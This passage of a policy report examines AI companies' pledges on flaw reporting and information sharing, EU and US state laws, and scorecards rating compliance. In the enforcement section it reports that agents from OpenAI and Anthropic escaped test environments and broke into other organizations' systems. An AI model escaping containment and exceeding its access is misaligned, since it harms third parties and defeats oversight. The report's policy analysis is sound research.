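A company that signs the Code agrees to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to its most capable model on sale, a version with the fewest safeguards, and the model's written reasoning where it exists. The company may withhold this access only if it can show that the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already passed a full assessment. It may not train its models on the evaluators' tests without their permission.

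The company also promises not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing their findings. This amounts to both a legal and a technical safe harbor, since suspending a researcher's account would be technical retaliation. Few companies have volunteered a similar promise.

In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings to threaten anyone. They must also follow the company's published disclosure procedure, which can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings. That is about six weeks, or about half the 90 days of confidentiality that Longpre and colleagues suggested. A longer delay is allowed only when "exceptionally necessary", for example if publication would materially increase the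 danger.

The main weakness is that the company chooses the evaluators. It must publish its selection criteria, but it writes them and could set ones that only established organizations can meet. Someone who finds a jailbreak without having applied is probably not protected. The provision also concerns large-scale dangers, chiefly CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and mass manipulation, so a researcher studying whether a chatbot discriminates against job applicants might not qualify either.

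It is also unclear how the promise fits with the companies' bounties. Participants in Anthropic's biology bounty need the company's consent to reveal a jailbreak, even after it has been fixed. If they count as evaluators under the Code, that rule conflicts with the 30-day limit. Anthropic could argue that the bounty is a separate program, or that publishing a biology jailbreak would increase the danger.

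An evaluator who loses an account anyway may find the promise hard to enforce. The provision includes no appeal or complaint process, so the evaluator would have to hope that the AI Office chose to look into the case.

California's SB 53 protects employees who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, but not a bounty participant who has signed an NDA. It bars developers from using contracts to stop these employees from telling federal authorities or the state attorney general about catastrophic dangers, and from punishing them for doing so. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out that the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection.

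### Has either pledge expired?

| Element | California and New York | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Reward outsiders for reporting flaws | No duty | Code lists bounties for security holes; for model flaws they are only an example |
| Tell governments about dangerous capabilities | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Report on each new model under the Code |
| Tell governments about safety risks | Critical safety incidents | Serious incidents |
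| Tell governments about attempts to get around safeguards | Only as part of a critical safety incident | As part of a serious incident, or if the attempt undermines the company's safety case |
| Share information with other developers | No duty | No duty; Code recognizes voluntary agreements |
| Protect outside researchers (in neither pledge) | No duty | Code protects selected evaluators |

The vulnerability-reporting pledge hasn't expired, because no binding rule in the table requires its central promise, an incentive for outsiders to report vulnerabilities. The Code includes bounties for security holes, but it is voluntary rather than a regulation that has come into force, and a company can satisfy it without offering bounties.

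It is harder to say whether laws have replaced the information-sharing pledge. European law now covers much of what the companies promised to tell governments, and in more precise terms. But the companies made the pledge to the White House, which called it a bridge to government action and presumably meant action in the United States. Even if foreign and state laws count, none of them requires the companies to establish or join a forum for shared standards, which was their firmest commitment. The promise to work toward sharing information with each other therefore still applies, even to a company that thinks the law has replaced its promise to governments.

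### How officials have used the laws

The first big test is in Europe, where the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October 2026 after their agents left test environments and broke into other organizations' systems, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported. The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The office asked about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Under the 2023 pledge, officials who found a company's account inadequate could ask for more information but could not require it.

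On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal proceedings that month, though the decision might slip into January (relayed in Faisal (2026), *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). Two days later the Commission was still "currently assessing" the companies' replies (Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). For a company with $50 billion in yearly sales, a fine of 3% would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

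The companies may argue that the AI Act doesn't apply when they test in their own labs whether an unreleased model can hack. The Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, which seems to cover these tests. Some lawyers think it does, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

One possible reply is that the exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", and the agents attacked real computers, although the drafters probably had planned trials in mind, not escapes. Another is that the exemption would be much harder to claim for a model already on sale. A third is that the Code covers a model's whole life, including development before release, although a voluntary code can't extend the law behind it.

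The exemption makes sense while an experiment affects only the lab, but not once an agent breaks into someone else's system. The Commission therefore has the better argument about the law's purpose, though the companies may have the better one about its wording. If the companies win, Europe's rules could miss many of the incidents during developers' own tests.

It is too early to judge the American laws. California's incident reports are exempt from its public records law, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first yearly summary as due on 1 January 2027. Until then, outsiders can't tell how many incidents, if any, developers have reported. A total of zero could mean that nothing serious had happened, that the definition of an incident was too narrow, or that companies had not reported incidents they should have.

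### Proposals in Congress

Three federal proposals could change what the US government learns from developers, but none was law in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations of advanced models. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, so officials could see some problems without waiting for a report. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

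If Congress creates a reporting duty, California and New York could each accept compliance with it instead of with their own reporting rules, provided the federal duty was at least roughly as strict. New York would still require a copy of each report, but California's law does not, so California officials might learn less than they do now.

### Could reporting laws make companies less candid?

A law that requires companies to report what they know gives them a reason to avoid finding out more. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may already lead developers to ignore jailbreak reports. As evidence, they cite OpenAI's testimony in April 2026 for SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm caused by frontier AI. Anthropic lobbied against the bill, and OpenAI withdrew its support after a public backlash. The testimony shows that OpenAI cared about liability, but not that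 it ignored any report because of it.

The Frontier Model Forum also worries that companies will share less if taking part in an exchange can trigger a duty to report. Under New York's law, for example, the 72-hour reporting period starts when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If Microsoft told Anthropic that criminals had used Claude in a deadly attack, the message could start that period for Anthropic. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer that a company not receive such messages.

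The problem is smaller for jailbreaks, which make up much of what the Forum's members exchange. A warning about a jailbreak that nobody has used to cause harm doesn't trigger a state incident report. States also penalize companies for failing to report an incident, not for having one, so a company that knows about an incident is safer reporting it than hiding it. The problem would be greater under the SAFE AI Act, which would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so a company's own report could become evidence against it.

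The usual way to encourage sharing is to protect companies from the legal risks it creates. In 2015, Congress shielded companies from lawsuits and antitrust claims for sharing warnings about cyberattacks under set rules. Current AI laws offer much less protection. California and New York exempt incident reports from public records requests, but neither state's law expressly bars a victim's lawyers from obtaining them. Under the Code, companies recognize that reporting an incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", which may reassure them but wouldn't necessarily bind a court.

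A good protection would stop anyone from using a report made promptly and honestly as evidence against the company that sent it. Victims could still sue using logs, witnesses and other evidence that would have existed without the report. By contrast, limiting liability for the harm itself, as SB 3444 would have done, would weaken a company's reason to fix the flaw.

Lawmakers can also require companies to keep records, so that they cannot claim ignorance. Companies that sign the Code agree to track information that might explain a future incident and keep incident records for at least five years. A company that deleted an awkward jailbreak report could then be in more trouble than one that kept it. Combining that duty with protection for honest reports would address companies' fear of being sued over what they disclose and the public's fear that they will disclose nothing.

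## How have outside assessors scored the two pledges, and what do the scores measure?

The most detailed scorecard gave the sixteen signatories an average of 34% for the vulnerability-reporting pledge and 53% for the information-sharing pledge at the end of 2024. Both figures depend heavily on how the scorers interpreted the promises. On a literal reading, half of the companies had kept the vulnerability-reporting pledge, and all of them had done the one thing they firmly committed to in the information-sharing pledge.

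Assessors have also measured different things. An auditor who tested how easily people could report a flaw gave Nvidia full marks, while researchers who looked for a bounty gave it none.

### The main study

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, called indicators. Two concern vulnerability reporting and four concern information sharing. A company earned one point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met. The researchers collected information up to 31 December 2024 and ignored leaks, news reports and other people's analysis. They searched by hand and used Perplexity, an AI search engine, to look for anything they had missed.

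With 16 companies, this meant 480 decisions. Two researchers made each decision independently, giving a source and a quotation, and agreed on 363 of them (75.6%). The whole team settled the rest. The agreement is weaker than that figure suggests, because companies earned about 53% of all the points, and two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree about half the time. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on ambiguous wording in the commitments, which is plausible, since a phrase like "work toward" can be interpreted in different ways.

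Across all eight commitments, OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. Vulnerability reporting had the second-lowest average score, above only the security of model weights, and information sharing had the fourth-highest.

### Two points for one promise

The companies earned 11 of the 32 available points for vulnerability reporting, or 34.4%. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each received the maximum of two points. Adobe, Amazon, Google, Inflection and Meta each received one. Apple, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI received none.

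Wang and colleagues gave one point for creating a new bounty, contest or prize for model flaws, and another for adding AI systems to an existing bug bounty. But the pledge joins the two with "or", so a company needs to do only one to meet it.

The scorers gave one point for starting a new bug bounty and another for extending an existing one, so Inflection and Google each scored 50% even though both did what they had promised. Inflection had no bounty to extend, so it got a point only for starting one, a closed pilot for invited security researchers. Google extended its long-running bounty to attacks specific to generative AI, and lost a point for not creating a new one.

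If either route earns full credit, eight of the 16 companies comply, and the average score rises from 34% to 50%. The other eight companies still score zero.

The count could still change with a stricter or more generous reading:

| What counts as keeping the pledge | Signatories that kept it at the end of 2024 |
|---|---|
| A new bounty aimed at model flaws | 4, or 3 without OpenAI |
| Either a new bounty or AI coverage in an existing one | 8 |
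| Either route, with unclear cases decided in the company's favor | 11 |

OpenAI's place in the top row is doubtful. Under the scorers' criteria, a new bounty must encourage people to disclose "model vulnerabilities and safety issues", but OpenAI's 2024 bounty rules excluded jailbreaks from payment. The standard for the top row is also too strict on Google, which was paying for reports of attacks on generative AI, but through an existing program.

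The three unclear cases are Cohere, Apple and Salesforce. Cohere had an invitation-only bounty but published too little about it for the scorers to judge. Apple had extended its bounty to Private Cloud Compute, the servers it built to process AI requests privately, but the scorers decided that this didn't cover the AI itself. Salesforce had a bounty but didn't specify that its AI systems were in scope. Scale AI is an easier case because it put up prize money for Humanity's Last Exam, a project unrelated to reporting dangerous behavior in a model.

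The figure in the middle row could also be one too high. The scorers credited Amazon based on a bounty page they consulted in May 2025, so the bounty's AI coverage may have started after their cutoff.

### Points for joining an organization

For information sharing, the companies earned 34 of 64 points, or 53%. The average hides large differences between the four indicators:

| Indicator | Companies with the point | Share | What earned it |
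|---|---|---|---|
| Shares non-public information with other companies | 9 | 56.3% | Mostly membership of the Frontier Model Forum |
| Shares non-public information with governments | 2 | 12.5% | Testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute |
| Belongs to a forum for safety standards | 16 | 100% | Membership of the institute's consortium |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 | 43.8% | Mostly membership of the Frontier Model Forum |

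All 16 companies had joined the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which NIST set up. Wang and colleagues accepted the consortium as a forum for developing standards, but found no evidence that members used it to share sensitive information with each other or the government. They gave no further points for joining.

The scorers were more generous to the Frontier Model Forum, giving each of its six members one point for sharing information with other companies and another for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks. Those 12 points are more than a third of the total. Yet the members did not announce their information-sharing agreement until March 2025, three months after the cutoff. The scorers relied on the Forum's description of itself and, in Amazon's case, on a company blog post. These sources describe the Forum's purpose but are weak evidence that anyone had used it.

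Without those 12 points, the average for the pledge falls from 53% to 34%. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft drop from 75% to 25%, and OpenAI and Anthropic from 100% to 50%. Removing all 12 would be too harsh, because some sharing took place before the agreement. Anthropic had briefed other developers on many-shot jailbreaking, so it deserved at least one of its points, though not for the reason the scorers gave. Public documents from 2024 aren't enough to determine whether the other five members deserved any of theirs.

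The scorers also treated other groups unevenly. IBM and Salesforce each received the point for sharing with other companies because they belonged to the AI Alliance, which promotes open AI development. Adobe did not receive it for working with a coalition that develops labels for AI-generated content, because the scorers saw no exchange of non-public information there. They cite no such exchange in the AI Alliance either, and did not credit the Alliance as a forum that shares information on risks. Scale AI has the same point in the summary of results but not in the detailed explanation of its score. If the explanation is right, eight companies earned the point instead of nine.

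Companies earned 30 of the 34 points by joining an organization. The other four were two for testing agreements, Scale AI's disputed point, and one that Stability AI earned for promising to share information about child sexual abuse material.

In another way, the scoring was too strict. The companies' only firm commitment was to establish or join a forum for shared standards, and all 16 had done so. They pledged only to "work toward" sharing information with governments, but to earn the point for this, a company needed a "sustained and proactive mechanism" for passing on non-public information. The resulting 12.5% is useful as the share of signatories with a documented channel to the government, but it is a poor measure of broken promises. Google and Microsoft have since signed similar testing agreements, so four of the 16 companies, or 25%, would now earn the point under the same rule.

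### What does a zero mean?

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a zero can mean either that a company did nothing or that it did something and didn't publish it. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, requires companies to publish anything, so a company could keep both pledges in full and still score zero.

The zeros for vulnerability reporting are more reliable than the zeros for information sharing. A bounty that nobody can find attracts no reports, so the lack of any public trace is good evidence that a company had no open bounty. Invitation-only programs like Cohere's are the main exception. A company may have good reasons to keep a warning to a government confidential, so it could have sent one without leaving a public trace.

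The researchers argue that their method makes comparisons fairer because companies control their own scores by deciding what to publish. But the method also favors companies with staff to write about their good work. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% across all eight commitments, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Some of this gap may reflect better documentation as well as better conduct.

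The scores also can't show what the pledges achieved. OpenAI, for example, gets credit for a bounty it launched three months before signing. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%, but the researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such a promise, explaining what they have done and whether they would have done it anyway. A company could easily exaggerate how much the promise influenced it, but outsiders could at least check a dated list of changes.

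### An audit with test reports

In February 2024, a researcher writing in a personal capacity audited the reporting channels of the 15 companies that had signed by then, scoring Google and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, separately. The researcher looked up how to report security holes and model flaws to each company, sent test reports, and gave each company a score out of 20.

The average score was about 11. A company could have scored 17 just by listing an email address and answering the messages sent to it, and only Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Nvidia scored higher. Companies handled security holes much better than model flaws. They were able to make themselves easy to reach, since the researcher found every company's press contact within minutes, and each was an ordinary email address.

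The table compares these scores with the two pledge scores from Wang and colleagues.

| Company | Reporting channels, February 2024 (out of 20) | Vulnerability-reporting pledge, end of 2024 | Information-sharing pledge, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe | 6 | 50% | 25% |
| Amazon | 6 | 50% | 75% |
| Anthropic | 13 | 100% | 100% |
| Apple | Had not signed | 0% | 25% |
| Cohere | 12 | 0% | 25% |
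| Google | 20 (Google DeepMind 18) | 50% | 75% |
| IBM | 5 | 0% | 50% |
| Inflection | 16 | 50% | 25% |
| Meta | 14 | 50% | 75% |
| Microsoft | 18 | 100% | 75% |
| Nvidia | 20 | 0% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 12 | 100% | 100% |
| Palantir | 5 | 0% | 25% |
| Salesforce | 9 | 0% | 50% |
| Scale AI | 4 | 0% | 50% |
| Stability AI | 1 | 0% | 50% |

Nvidia and OpenAI seem to have switched ranks between the two assessments, but both pairs of scores can be right. Nvidia had an exceptionally clear and easy way to report model flaws, but the later scorers found no bounty. OpenAI had a bounty but lost eight points in the audit for the quality of its channels. Someone with a jailbreak to report in early 2024 would probably have had an easier time with Nvidia, while someone who wanted to be paid for finding a security hole would have gone to OpenAI.

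Nvidia fell short of the pledge's wording, which promises an incentive, but did much of what the pledge was meant to do. OpenAI made reports harder to send, though it arguably kept to the wording. The audit is closer to the UK government's 2023 request for a reporting process that works.

Companies with some kind of AI bounty averaged 13 out of 20 in the audit, against 8 for the rest. But Adobe and Amazon each received credit for a bounty and scored only 6, so offering a reward doesn't guarantee that a company has a good channel for reports.

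The audit is limited because one person carried it out only once, and because a prompt reply to a test message doesn't prove that a company would fix a real flaw. Google got a perfect score, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave got no acknowledgment when they used the feedback tools in its products in 2026. Google may have become less responsive, or it may answer people who use its security channel but not people who click a thumbs-down button.

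The scores are also nearly three years old, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have opened several new channels since. Repeating the audit would take little effort. In a better version, a tester would first need to get the companies' permission, then send each one the same realistic jailbreak, time the replies, and check a month later whether the jailbreak still worked.

### What the companies say about themselves

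In 2024, a year after the seven original signatories made their commitments, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked them how they had met each one. All but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the companies' own accounts showed progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on information sharing and outside reporting of flaws.

By the time of the study, eight signatories had published or discussed their own records: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. The scorers disagreed with some of the companies' claims.

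Salesforce cited its bug bounty for preventing AI-powered cyberattacks as evidence that it encouraged outsiders to find flaws. The scorers fairly gave it no points, because a bounty can help defend a company against attackers who use AI even if it doesn't cover the company's own AI. Salesforce could have earned the point by adding a sentence to its bounty rules saying that its own AI was covered.

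Meta said it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about what its models can and can't do, but the scorers counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Meta has a better case than Salesforce, because the pledge doesn't require the information to be private, and anything Meta publishes reaches other companies and governments too. Its argument holds for the capabilities of its models but not for attempts to get around safeguards, since publication is a bad way to share a working jailbreak. The scorers' decision made very little difference to Meta, which still received 75% for the pledge, mostly because it belonged to the Frontier Model Forum.

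Wang and colleagues praise a page where Anthropic lists all its voluntary commitments, describes what it has done on each, and shows where its promises to different governments overlap. The page makes Anthropic's claims easier to check, but Anthropic still chooses the evidence, and the researchers don't treat the page as proof that Anthropic has met any commitment.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

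A later scorecard, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covers some of the same ground. It scored 13 developers of foundation models (large, general-purpose models on which other products run) on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six. All 13 could respond to their draft scores. The two scorers agreed on 89.4% of their first decisions, noticeably more than in the study of the White House commitments.

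The index covers only six signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta and OpenAI. Adobe, Apple, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia declined to take part, and Stability AI didn't respond.

Seven of the indicators concern what a developer does after releasing a model. Four of these are close to the subjects of this report:

- whether the developer runs a public bug bounty that covers the model;
- whether it clearly defines how outsiders can report flaws in the model;
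- whether it discloses its policy on legal action against good-faith researchers;
- whether it coordinates evaluation with government bodies.

The other three concern disclosure of security incidents, disclosure of misuse, and user feedback.

IBM earned all seven points, OpenAI five, Amazon and Anthropic four each, Google three and Meta two. IBM's score changed the most from the earlier scorecards. It had scored 5 out of 20 in the audit and zero for vulnerability reporting at the end of 2024, but its full marks here mean that by late 2025 it had a public bounty covering its main model. On the "or" reading, that raises the number of signatories that have kept the vulnerability-reporting pledge from eight to at least nine.

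Anthropic, by contrast, had received both points for bounties from Wang and colleagues, but Wan and colleagues withheld the bounty point because it did not disclose key terms of its program. OpenAI got the point for describing its bounty in detail. Anthropic's program existed in both 2024 and 2025, but the newer index measures how much a company tells the public, so a generous program with undisclosed terms can score worse than a modest one that is described publicly.

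The safe harbor indicator has a similar weakness. The index's brief definition requires a company to disclose its policy on legal action, but that policy may protect very few people. IBM earned this point although its policy may not cover research on biased answers.

The index also allows a rough comparison with companies that never signed. The six signatories earned 60% of the points for conduct after release, and the seven other companies earned 29%. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI scored zero. This gap is weak evidence that the pledges had an effect, because five of the six signatories wrote their own reports and only two of the seven other companies did. Companies that write their own reports tend to score about twice as high on the index as a whole. The two non-signatories that wrote their own, AI21 Labs and Writer, earned 79% of the points for conduct after release, compared with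 60% for the five signatories that did. The comparison covers too few companies to show that the pledges had no effect.

The index barely measures the information-sharing pledge. Its indicator on governments covers evaluation, so a company could earn the point by letting officials test a model, even if it never told them about a jailbreak. None of the 100 indicators covers whether developers warn each other about flaws.

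This kind of index may also become harder to produce. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies the team contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, but only 30% did in 2025. The average score on all 100 indicators fell from 58 to 41, though the team had changed many of the questions and made some stricter.

These two scorecards are not fully independent, because Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both. They also worked on the 2024 paper that called for safe harbors, and their interest in protecting outside researchers may explain why the index covers such protection. Klyman joined Google in October 2025, and the team says it finalized the scores before then.

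### Grades from expert reviewers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) combines reviewers' safety grades for companies with a survey that the companies can answer, which can reveal practices they have never described in public. The grades cover far more than the two pledges, so they can't replace a count of bounties or warnings.

One of its findings does bear on information sharing. Only three of the seven companies it examined, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. A company that hasn't looked for such capabilities could belong to every forum and answer every question from officials honestly and still have little of value to share, which an assessor who counts only channels would miss.

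Scorecards that rely on public documents could become less informative even if companies share more, because more of that sharing may be private. If OpenAI sent Google ten urgent warnings next year and published none of them, its information-sharing score would not change. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together technology companies and civil society groups, reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to see how 13 organizations document the effects of their models. It found that developers increasingly share information privately, and that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on private disclosure.
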